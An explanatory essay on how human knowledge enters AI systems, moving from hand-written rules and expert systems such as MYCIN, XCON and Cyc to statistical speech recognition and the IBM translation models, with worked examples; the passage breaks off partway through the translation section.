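# The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data: From Hand-Written Rules to Deep Learning in AI

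## How human knowledge gets into an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer programs for tasks that people do with knowledge and judgment, such as translating a letter or diagnosing a disease. Developers can write this knowledge down themselves or have a program extract it from examples, and nearly every system combines the two. Over about fifty years, developers have come to rely much more on examples. The best-known slogan for this shift is the title of an essay by three Google researchers, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Pereira, 2009), which calls for relying on data instead of chasing elegant theories.

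### One choice, three methods

Writers sometimes type "weather" when they mean "whether". Both are real words, so a spell checker that only looks words up in a list will miss the mistake. In their late-1990s study *A Winnow-Based Approach to Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction*, Golding and Roth cite an estimate that such errors make up between 25% and over 50% of observed spelling errors. To catch them, a program has to work out the right word from the rest of the sentence.

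One way is to write a rule. The free grammar checker LanguageTool uses patterns that describe errors. For example, "bed" followed by "English" should probably be "bad English". A rule for "weather" and "whether" could mark "weather" directly before "or not" and suggest "whether". That catches the error in "I don't know weather or not she swims", but it also wrongly marks "We sail in this weather or not at all". The rule's writer therefore adds an exception, then moves on to another pattern, perhaps "weather to" plus a verb. A person supplies the word pair, the patterns, the exceptions and the knowledge of English behind them. No data is used unless the writer tests the rule on some text. Brenneis (2018), in *Development of neural network based rules for confusion set disambiguation in LanguageTool*, calls this work time-consuming and prone to errors, and it needs someone who knows the language.

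LanguageTool can also find errors by counting n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. Its *Finding errors using n-gram data* explains how the checker uses sequences of up to three words. For "I don't know weather she swims", the program looks up how often "don't know weather", "know weather she" and "weather she swims" occur in a very large collection of text, then does the same with "whether" in place of "weather". If the second set of counts is enough times larger than the first, it reports an error. A person adds one line to a file. The sample line in LanguageTool's *Adding n-gram data rules* consists of two words and the number 10, which sets how much larger the second set of counts must be. The line contains no grammar, and the program relies on the counts instead. The counts take up 11 gigabytes, and the method fails when they don't include the exact sequence. Brenneis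 gives the example "We go too Gimli's birthday party". The table of counts has no entry for "go to Gimli", so the program misses the error, though a reader of English would spot it.

The third method uses a neural network, a program that turns its input into numbers and passes them through layers of simple arithmetic. In *Transformer-Based Real-Word Spelling Error Feedback with Configurable Confusion Sets*, Zesch, Gardner and Bexte (2025) used BERT, a network that Google had already trained to fill in hidden words in ordinary text. They hid the word being checked and compared the probabilities that the network gave to the two candidates. If the other word was at least ten times as probable as the one written, the program reported an error. Nobody wrote a rule for "whether" or trained the network on this pair in particular. Zesch and colleagues supplied 52 sets of confusable words, including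 "weather" and "whether", and chose the factor of ten.

The program worked well on news text. In 10,000 sentences it made 15,960 checks and raised 13 false alarms, only three of which Zesch and colleagues counted as clear mistakes. It missed 0.5% of the errors they had planted. It did worse on real errors. On 49 sentences that Wikipedia editors had corrected, it missed 16% of the errors and raised false alarms in 8% of the corrected versions. This sample is small, but planted errors probably make the task look easier than it is.

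A current chatbot needs even less preparation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the standard textbook of the field, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous words. To make such a model choose between two answers, a user can describe the problem in a sentence and compare the probabilities of the answers, so the user contributes only the question at that point. Jurafsky and Martin classify the mood of a film fan's remark this way, by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative".

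### What the words mean

A corpus is a collection of text or speech that developers use to train or test a system. Golding and Roth worked mainly with the Brown corpus, which has 1 million words. Jurafsky and Martin put the Google n-gram corpus at 1 trillion words, and large language models now train on trillions to tens of trillions of tokens. A token, the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, is a word or part of a word. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but German tokens tend to be smaller. For example, the German title of one Einstein paper has 12 words and 27 tokens.

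A feature is a property of the input that a learning program uses to make a decision. To help a program choose between "weather" and "whether", Golding and Roth used two types of feature. One tests whether a particular word, such as "cloudy", occurs within ten words of the word in question. The other tests for a short pattern right beside it, such as "to" plus a verb, which suggests "whether". The human contribution was these two templates and a dictionary listing parts of speech. The program then filled in the templates from the corpus, producing 1,226 features for this pair.

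Most of those features are useless, and training separates them from the useful ones. Training uses examples to adjust numbers inside a program, called parameters. The model is the whole formula with its numbers filled in. In Golding and Roth's system, each feature starts with a weight of 0.1. For a given sentence, the program adds up the weights of all the features present and accepts "whether" if the sum exceeds 1. It changes the weights only after a wrong answer. If it wrongly rejected "whether", it multiplies the weights of the features present by 1.5; if it wrongly accepted the word, it multiplies them by a factor between 0.5 and 0.9. A feature therefore needs six increases from its starting weight before it is enough on its own for the program to accept "whether".

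The program can detect its mistakes only if each example has a label, the right answer for that example. Banko and Brill point out in *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem* that labels for this task are free because well-edited text already contains the right word. Few tasks have labels that are so easy to get.

Golding and Roth's program got all 61 test cases for this pair right, but always guessing the more common word would have scored 86.9%, so learning accounted for only eight of the correct answers. Learning did worse in an earlier experiment on newspaper text. In *A Bayesian hybrid method for context-sensitive spelling correction*, Golding found that always answering "whether" was right 92.2% of the time, while a program that used the words within three places of the gap was right only 90.2% of the time.

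Neural networks need a finer measure than right or wrong. The loss is the number that training pushes down. Brenneis also built a small network for LanguageTool, which produces one score for each of the two words, and its loss on a single example is

$$L = -\log\left(\frac{e^{y_{\text{right}}}}{e^{y_{\text{right}}} + e^{y_{\text{wrong}}}}\right)$$

The fraction turns the two scores into a probability for the right word. If the network gives "whether" a score of 2 and "weather" a score of 0, the probability of "whether" is 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if "whether" is correct and 2.13 if "weather" is correct. Two equal scores give a loss of 0.69, so a confident mistake raises the loss far more than a confident success lowers it. Language models use the same formula with every token in the vocabulary instead of two words, and developers report the average loss per token.

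Brenneis's network reads the two words before the gap and the two after it. It represents each word as a list of 64 numbers, set in an earlier round of training so that words with similar uses have similar lists. This lets the network handle sequences that never occur in its corpus. Its results were mixed compared with those of the n-gram counts. When both methods were tuned so that 99% of their alarms were correct, the network caught 95% of "to"/"too" errors, compared with 82% for the counts, but only 93% of "our"/"out" errors, compared with 98%.

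Connecting four words, each represented by 64 numbers, to two scores takes 512 weights. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each example. With 20,000 sentences, a plausible number for one pair, and the 1,000 passes that Brenneis used, the total is about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations, which a laptop can finish in seconds. This excludes the compute needed for the 64-number lists. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and trained on over 15 trillion tokens. The same rule, counted per token, gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 600 trillion times as many.

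The last term is inductive bias: what a learner assumes before it meets any data, so that it ends up with some solutions and not others. Golding's program assumed that each nearby word is a separate piece of evidence. In symbols, the probability of the surrounding words c₁ to cₖ, given the word w in the gap, is a simple product:

$$p(c_1, \ldots, c_k \mid w) = p(c_1 \mid w) \times \cdots \times p(c_k \mid w)$$

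The assumption lets the program learn from a few hundred examples, because the whole context need not have appeared before. But it is false, as with Golding's example of "united" and "nations", which the program counts as separate evidence for "peace" over "piece" although they nearly always appear together.

Banko and Brill give an example of a sentence that requires word order to interpret. It begins "On a sunny day whether she swims or not" and later mentions the water's temperature. "Sunny" and "temperature" both suggest "weather" rather than "whether". A program that only counts nearby words cannot use their order, even with a larger corpus. Somebody has to change its features or its architecture, the fixed arrangement of calculations whose numbers are set by training. BERT's architecture uses word order on both sides of the missing word. It assumes less about English and needs far more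 text to compensate.

### Where people supply knowledge

The networks still relied on human knowledge. Much of it went in earlier, at points that are easy to overlook once the system is running.

| Entry point | Choosing between "weather" and "whether" | A large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Mark "weather or not", with exceptions | Text patterns that help split raw text into tokens |
| Features | "Cloudy" within ten words; "to" plus a verb | Tokens as input; the network forms the rest in training |
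| Architecture | Add up the weights and compare the sum with 1 | Usually a transformer, a many-layered network design |
| Choice of data | Edited prose with few misspellings | Which sources and languages go into the corpus |
| Labels | The word that stands in the edited text | Good answers to sample questions and commands |
| Objective | Few wrong choices | Accurate prediction of the next token, then other goals |
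| Instructions around the finished model | The list of word pairs; the factor of ten | Standing instructions ahead of each user's message |

In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the label is the next token, which the text already supplies, just as edited text supplies the label "whether". Jurafsky and Martin describe a further stage, instruction tuning, in which developers continue the training on hundreds of thousands of questions and commands with suitable responses. After that comes the system prompt, a text that the developer silently places before whatever the user types. It can be as short as a request to answer concisely and correctly, or it can run to many pages. Hand-written rules are still used at the start of the process, since tokenization systems rely on patterns that people wrote.

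People now write down a different kind of knowledge, though. Whoever wrote the "weather or not" rule was stating a fact about English. Zesch and colleagues used their list of 52 sets to specify which mistakes matter to a teacher, and their factor of ten to specify how many false alarms a teacher will put up with.

### A short chronology

The most prominent AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s were expert systems, which drew conclusions from if-then rules that developers wrote with human specialists. Statistical methods spread from the 1980s, first in speech recognition and then across language processing. People designed the features these methods used, and a corpus determined how much each feature counted.

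Starting in 2012, deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, replaced most hand-designed features in image and speech recognition with features that the networks learned themselves. Large language models followed from about 2020. A single network, pretrained on a very large corpus, could take on many different tasks from written instructions.

These periods overlap a good deal. By 2018 LanguageTool had rules, counts and small networks in the same program, and in May 2026 it still offered an editor for hand-written rules. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) nevertheless sees the whole history as moving toward general methods that use more computation and less human knowledge.

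### Two questions

More data and more parameters can do little more to improve how well a model chooses between "weather" and "whether", whatever its size. Harder tasks leave more room for improvement, but gains there depend on whether the loss keeps falling and whether a lower loss still means better performance on the task. The loss can fall without performance improving.

A larger corpus can replace a rule about English, but it is much less clear that it can replace the developers' choice of corpus or a teacher's decision about which errors a class should work on this week.

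## Rules and ontologies written by hand

LanguageTool's "weather or not" rule matches a pattern and suggests a correction without relying on any other rule. In an expert system, one rule can use another's conclusion as a condition, so a few hundred short rules can cover a problem that nobody could describe in a single rule. But somebody has to get those rules from human specialists.

### From facts to a diagnosis

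An expert system keeps its rules separate from the facts of a case, and a general procedure applies the rules to the facts. The best-documented example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics for serious infections. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes a version with 200 rules, and by 1978 there were almost 500. One rule applies to a bacterium whose identity is uncertain. If it stains gram-negative (a standard laboratory test), is rod-shaped and lives in oxygen, the program assigns a strength of 0.8 to the conclusion that it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae.

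MYCIN uses backward chaining, which means it starts from the question it must answer and works back to the facts it needs. Suppose a laboratory has grown a bacterium from the blood of a patient with severe burns. MYCIN starts with the question of whether any organism needs treatment. One rule makes this depend on whether the organism is causing significant disease. Another rule treats significant disease as likely if the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule can infer where the sample came from, so the program prompts the physician, who types "blood".

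Next comes the organism's identity. Suppose two rules, made up for this example, both point to *Pseudomonas*, a dangerous bacterium that often infects burns. The first has a strength of 0.6 and applies to a gram-negative rod in a patient with severe burns. The second has a strength of 0.5 and applies to a patient with a certain kind of skin sore. The program asks for the stain and the shape, because a laboratory will know them, then about the burns and the sores. All the answers fit, so both rules apply. MYCIN calls these strengths certainty factors (CF), and it combines two positive ones like this:

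$$CF = CF_1 + CF_2(1 - CF_1) = 0.6 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.8$$

The first rule falls 0.4 short of full certainty, and the second closes half of that gap, bringing the total to 0.8. The order of the rules makes no difference. Doubtful facts lower the result, because a rule's certainty is multiplied by that of its least certain condition. If the physician enters the stain with a certainty of 0.8, the first rule contributes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the total falls to 0.74.

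*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the project's own history, describes the faults of this arithmetic. Weak evidence adds up too fast. Ten rules with a strength of 0.2 each reach 0.89 together. If any one of three symptoms supports a conclusion with a strength of 0.5, the rule writer has to enter three rules, which together give 0.875 for a patient with all three symptoms. In early versions, a single contrary rule could cancel eight or nine supporting ones, until the team changed how positive and negative factors combine. The formula also treats every rule as separate evidence, as Golding's spelling program did with the words "united" and "nations".

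### Knowledge before inference

The argument for building programs from hand-written rules came from DENDRAL, a Stanford project that began in 1965. DENDRAL worked out the structure of an organic molecule from its chemical formula and its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments the molecule breaks into. A general procedure could list every structure the formula allowed, but for one compound with 20 carbon atoms the list had more than 14 million structures. Chemists' rules about how particular groups of atoms break apart, together with data from a second kind of spectrum, reduced the list to one structure.

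Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's leaders, concluded that a program's performance depends mainly on its specific knowledge and only secondarily on its power of inference. The way to improve DENDRAL was to add more knowledge of chemistry. This was a change from much earlier AI research, which had looked for general methods of solving problems. It also created a new job, turning an expert's knowledge into a program's knowledge base. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits Feigenbaum with naming this work "knowledge engineering".

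In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded all of MYCIN's certainty factors to coarser scales and reran ten meningitis cases. With steps of 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the recommended drugs in none. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the drugs in three. So the content of the rules mattered much more than the exact numbers. The recommendations also changed less than the lists partly because one drug often covers many organisms.

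### MYCIN against the specialists

Medical cases often have no single right answer to score a program against, so Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, had specialists judge MYCIN's advice. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a program was involved.

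Evaluators found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, ranging from 42.5% to 62.5%. The treatment actually given scored 57.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN also covered every treatable infection, as did only three of the five specialists.

MYCIN received 52 favorable ratings out of 80, only two more than the best specialist. The evaluation covered just ten cases, and a person had already examined each patient and written up the findings, which is much of a physician's work. The judges also disagreed with one another. MYCIN was marked down in one case for prescribing penicillin alone, although four of the eight judges had prescribed the same. Still, the result is good evidence that a program with a few hundred hand-written rules could choose drugs from a written case about as well as specialists in the field. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN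 for routine use. Yu and colleagues had left open what it would cost, who would be legally responsible and whether physicians would accept it.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

Industry's best-known expert system, R1, later renamed XCON, checked customers' orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker. Digital let its customers choose components almost freely. A typical system had about 90 of them, and orders often lacked an essential part or combined parts that did not work together. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how R1 succeeded after Digital had tried several times to automate the checking with ordinary programs and failed.

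R1 works forward from the customer's order. It applies a rule that fits the current situation, such as one that adds a missing cable or puts a circuit board in a slot. That changes the situation, so other rules fit, and the program continues until none do. If two rules fit and one is a special case of the other, R1 uses the special case. The rules are detailed enough that R1 seldom has to search among alternatives or undo a step.

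McDermott gives the program's size up to 1980. The later counts come from Polit's *R1 And Beyond* and Soloway's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987).

| Date | Rules | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype that configures simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | First full version for one computer model |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten, with redundant rules removed |
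| December 1980 | 850 | Can also plan the floor layout of a machine room |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Configures all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year |

In its formal test, R1 made 12 mistakes on 50 orders, all of them easy to fix, and the six experts who checked its work were extremely impressed. But in regular use from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Some of the reports came from typing errors or misunderstandings, but roughly a quarter of all orders exposed a real fault in the rules or the component data. Digital had expected at least 90% of orders to come out right. McDermott attributed the shortfall to R1 having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

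XCON paid off anyway. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reports that it was saving $25 million a year by the time it configured almost every Digital computer. But Polit calls maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's first support group had 12 people, and those who maintained the rules needed about three months to learn the programming language. Later the company ran a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. If half of 6,200 rules change in a year, about 12 change every working day. By 1987 Digital was moving XCON to a new rule language, RIME, because the old program had become too hard to change.

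A better language does help. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing at AT&T* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes a similar program for telephone equipment. Its developers described the products in a formal notation, and the software checked the descriptions for contradictions. They found this easier to maintain, but AT&T kept changing its products, so knowledge about some of them still changed almost as fast as XCON's.

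### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Researchers called the slow transfer of knowledge from people to programs the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". Part of the problem was that experts couldn't state everything they knew when asked. McDermott got most of R1's rules by showing experts its output and waiting for them to object. A single mistake would remind them of several related facts. For two parts of the task, the experts insisted that they had told McDermott everything, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures. They had left things out, and he had to remove the procedures.

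Sometimes nobody thought to tell the developers what the program was for. Digital had wanted R1 largely to add missing components to incomplete orders. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that it was adding them, because the factory's practice was to build what it could while somebody asked the customer about the rest. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and R1's plans for them were useless on the factory floor until developers added about 50 rules.

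Rules also interfere with one another. *A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development* (1987) lists the usual complaints: rules that apply when they shouldn't, rules that run in the wrong order, and programs that are awkward to modify. People were supposed to be able to add a rule without rereading the others. MYCIN's developers were already arguing about this in February 1976. Victor Yu had written meningitis rules with strengths as low as 0.05, too weak to matter except in combination. Clancey objected that nobody can weigh such weak evidence without seeing the rest of the case. Jan Aikins asked whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without damaging Yu's.

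Rare cases took twice as many rules as the basic task. McDermott had guessed that the April 1979 prototype held about half the knowledge it needed, but it held only a third. By 1987 the prototype's 250 rules would have made up 4% of the total, though by then the program also covered more machines. McDermott warned Digital not to expect the additions to end, comparing the program to a human expert, who is never finished while alive.

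### Cyc: writing down common sense

MYCIN can use only the facts about patients that its rules mention, so it cannot infer that a person who died last year does not have a fever today. Douglas Lenat thought this narrowness explained why expert systems failed on unfamiliar cases and why adding to them stayed so slow. His own programs for discovering mathematical ideas had started well, then stalled once they had used up their initial rules. In 1984 he therefore started Cyc, an attempt to write down the everyday knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader has it.

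At the center of Cyc is an ontology, a formal list of concepts and the relations between them, readable by machines. Its authors write their statements in a logical language, CycL. In ordinary logical notation, one such statement is

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Animal}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(\text{FemaleAnimal}(y) \land \text{Mother}(x, y))\big)$$

This means that for every animal x there is a female animal y that is the mother of x. MYCIN's rules could only test properties of things already on record, such as a particular blood culture. CycL can express that something exists without identifying it, and it can make statements about beliefs or other statements. Most of its rules hold only by default; for example, birds fly unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Cyc divides its knowledge into contexts called microtheories, so it can record that Dracula is a vampire in the novel and that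 there are no vampires in the real world.

Such an expressive language makes inference slow. No procedure can settle every question in it, and a general one may search for a very long time. Cyc's developers therefore wrote more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules, each fast at one kind of problem, and used the general method only as a last resort. This fits poorly with Feigenbaum's argument, because Cyc had far more knowledge than any other expert system and its developers still had to put a great deal of work into inference.

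In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take about 350 person-years. After some four decades it had taken around 2,000, and the knowledge base held roughly 30 million statements. The plan was for people to enter knowledge by hand only until Cyc had enough to read ordinary text, perhaps by the mid-1990s, and then learn mostly on its own. Cyc never reached that point, so the project's main prediction failed. It did produce useful applications, such as one that helped medical researchers at the Cleveland Clinic find patients who met a study's criteria. But narrower systems can do similar work, and customers still needed specialists to add the knowledge for each new field. Outsiders could seldom test the full system, so it is hard to know how much of its common sense worked.

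### Ten thousand dollars a page

Project Halo measured the cost of this kind of work. Vulcan, the company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, wanted a program that could answer science questions and explain its answers. In a trial that ended in 2003, three teams, including one from Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, each encoded about 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook. Their programs then answered new questions in the style of the American Advanced Placement exam, which high-school students take for college credit. Chemistry professors graded both the answers and the explanations.

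The best programs did about well enough to earn a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, normally a passing grade. That was impressive, because the questions were new and many required several steps of reasoning. But encoding the text had cost about $10,000 a page, and at that rate a thousand-page introductory textbook on a single subject would cost $10 million. Cycorp's team scored lowest, even though it could draw on almost twenty years of collected common-sense knowledge. Much of the reason for collecting that knowledge was to make new subjects cheap to add, and it didn't do so here, though one trial in chemistry can't show how useful it is in other subjects.

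### What the defenders say

The main argument for hand-built knowledge is that people can check it. When MYCIN prompted a physician for information, the physician could type WHY to see which conclusion the program was working toward and which rules it was using. A doctor who thought a rule was wrong could point to it, and a developer could change it. A neural network's parameters can't be checked and corrected this way. MYCIN's explanations showed which rules the program used, but they included the medical reasons behind a rule only if somebody had written them down.

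Sound inference guarantees that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. Proof checkers, programs that verify each step of a mathematical argument, depend on this guarantee. MYCIN's certainty factors never provided it, and Cyc's default rules provide it only in part, since a later fact can overturn a conclusion. Even sound inference can reach a false conclusion from a false premise. Many of XCON's errors arose this way, for example when it reasoned correctly from a wrong component description.

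In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) accept that language models are far broader and easier to talk to than Cyc. They list 16 abilities a trustworthy system should have, including explaining its reasoning, weighing arguments for and against a claim, and keeping track of context. They argue that language models are weak at many of these and propose combining them with Cyc. A language model could translate between English and CycL and suggest new statements for people or Cyc to check. Cyc could test the model's answers for contradictions and generate true statements to train it on, including ones too obvious for anybody to publish.

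This would ease the worst part of the bottleneck, because people would review statements instead of writing them. But Lenat and Marcus report no experiment in which the combination beats a language model alone. The combination also adds a new source of error, because Cyc will reason correctly but from a wrong premise if the model mistranslates a sentence into logic.

### Where hand-built knowledge is in use

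The most ambitious plan for ontologies was the Semantic Web, in which publishers would mark up their pages so that programs could understand them. The 2009 essay argued against this plan, and it never covered the whole web. In 2025 and 2026, ontologies do best in professions that need shared terms and will pay people to maintain them. SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary for electronic health records, has more than 350,000 concepts with formal relations between them, so a hospital searching for patients with lung infections can also find those whose records mention only viral pneumonia. Biologists use the Gene Ontology, which has about 40,000 terms, to describe what genes do in any species. If an experiment picks out 200 genes, a program can test whether unusually many of them are involved in a process such as DNA repair.

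If-then rules are still common too. Hospital software uses them to warn about dangerous drug combinations, and manufacturers sell complicated products through configurators that descend from XCON. In these jobs, somebody has to be accountable for each decision, and there are reasonably few relevant facts.

Knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things, are much larger than hand-written ontologies and usually contain fewer logical rules. Wikidata, the free database that supports Wikipedia, has well over 100 million entries, added by volunteers and their programs. Google uses its own graph to show facts beside its search results. Companies also connect knowledge graphs to language models, so that a chatbot can look up who supplies a part instead of guessing. They increasingly use language models to fill in the graphs too, by extracting names and relations from company documents.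 People still choose which kinds of things and relations a graph should contain, and they correct the most important entries.

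## Counting instead of rules: speech recognition and translation

XCON's experts could spot a missing rule from its effects, but experts have less to guide them in writing rules for speech. Almost anyone can tell "sail" from "sell", but few people could describe the difference in their sound waves, which varies with the speaker, the microphone and the neighboring words. In the 1970s, IBM researchers began estimating such differences from recordings and text, and in the late 1980s they applied the same method to translation.

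### The noisy channel

The method treats speech as a message sent over a bad line. The speaker has a sequence of words W in mind, the channel turns it into a sound signal A, and the program has to work back from A to the most probable W:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W P(W \mid A) = \arg\max_W P(W)\,P(A \mid W)$$

The "arg max" is the W that maximizes the quantity after it. The second form follows from Bayes' rule, which also divides by P(A), but P(A) is the same for every W, so dropping it doesn't change which W is chosen.

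The two probabilities come from different data. P(W), the language model, is the probability that somebody would say these words, and a program can estimate it from any large collection of text. P(A|W), the acoustic model, is the probability that these words would produce this signal. Estimating it requires recordings with transcripts, which are much scarcer. "Sail" and "sale" sound alike, so the acoustic model gives them the same probability, and the choice between them depends on the language model.

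The same formula applies to translation. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, a Google patent application by Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008), a French sentence replaces the sound, as if the writer had thought in English and the channel had turned it into French. P(W) still comes from English text, and the other probability comes from French sentences paired with their English translations.

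No program can try every word sequence W. *Language Modeling for Automatic Speech Recognition Meets the Web* (Chelba, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2011) describes a vocabulary of a million words for Google's voice search, which allows 10³⁰ possible five-word queries. The program therefore extends only the most promising guesses and drops the rest.

### What a hidden Markov model adds

People say the same word at different speeds, so a program can't simply compare a recording with a stored one. A hidden Markov model handles this by splitting each word into states. A dictionary lists the sounds of "sail" as an s, a long a and an l, and the model gives each sound a few states in a fixed order. Every hundredth of a second, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, each with a set probability. If the probability of staying is 0.8, a state lasts five steps on average, or a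 twentieth of a second, but it can last much longer when a speaker drags out the vowel.

Each state also has its own probabilities for the sounds it produces. The program has the sounds but not the states, which is why the model is called "hidden". To get P(A|W), the program adds up the probabilities of all the paths through the states of W that could have produced the signal.

Nobody has to mark where each sound begins in the training recordings. The program starts from rough probabilities, works out which states probably produced each slice of sound, uses that to re-estimate the probabilities, and repeats. The model assumes that each slice depends only on its own state, which is false because a speaker's voice doesn't change every hundredth of a second.

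### Counting word pairs

For the language model, suppose the whole corpus is four sentences:

- the crew raised the sail
- the sail caught the wind
- the shop held a sale
- the wind dropped

A speaker then says either "the sail dropped" or "the sale dropped". A model that counts word pairs scores each sentence by multiplying the probability of each word given the one before it. "The" occurs six times and "sail" follows it twice, so P(sail | the) is 2/6. But "sail dropped" never occurs, so P(dropped | sail) is 0, and so is the product for the sentence. The other sentence also gets 0, so the program cannot choose between them.

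Smoothing moves some probability to pairs that the corpus lacks. Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer of IBM mixed the pair counts with the counts of single words. With f for a count, N for the 18 words in the corpus and illustrative weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the probability of a word w after a word v is

$$P(w \mid v) = 0.8\,\frac{f(vw)}{f(v)} + 0.2\,\frac{f(w)}{N}$$

Now "dropped" has a probability of 0.2 × 1/18, or 0.011, after either noun. After "the", "sail" has a probability of 0.289 and "sale" has a probability of 0.011. "The sail dropped" is therefore 26 times as probable as "the sale dropped", although neither sentence is in the corpus. Developers choose the weights by testing them on text they left out of the counts.

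Kneser-Ney smoothing, published in 1995, falls back on the number of different words that a word follows, rather than on how often it occurs. This helps with words such as "Angeles", which is common but nearly always follows "Los", so it is a poor guess after any other word. Slava Katz had tested another formula on only 100 sentences and judged it at least as good as Jelinek and Mercer's. Chen and Goodman showed in 1999 that Katz's formula did better on large training sets and Jelinek and Mercer's on small ones.

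### Hearsay-II and Harpy

In 1971, the US Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, began funding a five-year effort in speech understanding. The goal was to build systems that could handle continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. Carnegie Mellon University built two of the systems, both for looking up documents by voice.

Hearsay-II consisted of about a dozen separate modules, each covering one kind of knowledge, such as how syllables form words or which words can form a phrase. The modules posted hypotheses on a shared "blackboard", where any module could build on another's. Harpy's developers wrote a grammar of the allowed sentences, a pronunciation dictionary and rules for how sounds change where words meet, then compiled all of it in advance into a single network of about 15,000 states. To recognize speech, Harpy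 searched for the path through the network that best matched the sound, keeping only the best partial paths as it went.

Harpy understood 95% of its test sentences in 1976, and Hearsay-II understood about 90% of a smaller set. HWIM, from the company BBN, understood 44%, but its task was harder because its grammar allowed an average of 196 possible words at each point, compared with 33 for Harpy.

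Sutton is only partly right to count this contest as an early win for statistics over human knowledge. Harpy's search descended from Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program built on hidden Markov models. But Harpy dropped Dragon's probabilities for moving between states, and people had written its grammar, dictionary and sound rules, which put a great deal of human knowledge into a form that a fast, simple search could use.

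### IBM and the linguists

Jelinek, an information theorist, joined IBM in 1972 and led its speech group for most of the next two decades. The group was mostly engineers and physicists, with almost no linguists. It estimated both halves of the noisy-channel formula from data. By the mid-1980s, its Tangora system could take dictation with a 20,000-word vocabulary, as long as the speaker paused after each word.

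Jelinek is famous for saying that the recognizer improved every time he fired a linguist, but in the version he remembered, the linguist leaves rather than being fired. Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek* cites the 2009 edition of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, which gives the wording he recalled as "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up", from December 1988. In the mailing-list thread *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics*, Cox (2010) says that Jelinek's slides for a 2004 talk seem to cite a 1988 paper of his, though Cox could not tell whether it had appeared in print. In the same thread, Hammarström (2010) puts the remark in the early 1970s and remembers Jelinek referring in an award speech to what he "supposedly said". A reader of *very sad news* (2010), a blog post on Jelinek's death, names a 1996 article in which he discussed the origin. The 1988 date has the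 best support. Jelinek later published an article called *Some of my best friends are linguists* (2005).

Jelinek credited Mercer with saying "there's no data like more data" at a conference in 1985. Google's Franz and Brants (2006) used the phrase in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, which announced counts from a trillion words of web text.

In the mid-1980s DARPA began funding speech research again, with shared recordings and common tests so that groups could see whose method made fewer errors. Sphinx, finished at Carnegie Mellon in 1988, recognized continuous speech from speakers it had not been trained on. On a 997-word task it got 71% of words right with no language model, 94% with a list of permitted word pairs and 96% with probabilities for the pairs. Hidden Markov models, which Sphinx used, soon became the standard method. These systems still drew on linguistic knowledge. Part of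 Sphinx's accuracy came from sound units that its developers had designed for short words such as "the".

### Translation from parliamentary records

In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences saw no prospect of useful machine translation, and most American funding for it ended. IBM's group returned to the problem using the records of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both English and French. The group trained its 1993 models on about 1.8 million pairs of sentences.

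The third of these models, which Brants and colleagues summarize, uses four kinds of probability. They cover which French word an English word becomes, how many French words it becomes, where those words go in the sentence, and whether an extra French word appears with no English source. These would be easy to estimate by counting if somebody had already marked which word translates which. Because nobody had, the program has to learn the matches and the probabilities together, by the same repeated guessing that trains a hidden Markov model.

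The simplest of the IBM models, which ignores word order, can learn word translations from paired text without a dictionary. Suppose the corpus contains only "the sail" with "la voile" and "the sea" with "la mer". At first, each French word in a pair is equally likely to come from either English word. But "la" appears with "the" in both pairs, so after one round the probability that "the" becomes "la" is 0.5, while "voile" and "mer" get 0.25 each. "Sail" is now a more likely source of "voile" than "the" is. After the second round the probability of "la" rises to 0.6, and further rounds bring it close to 1.

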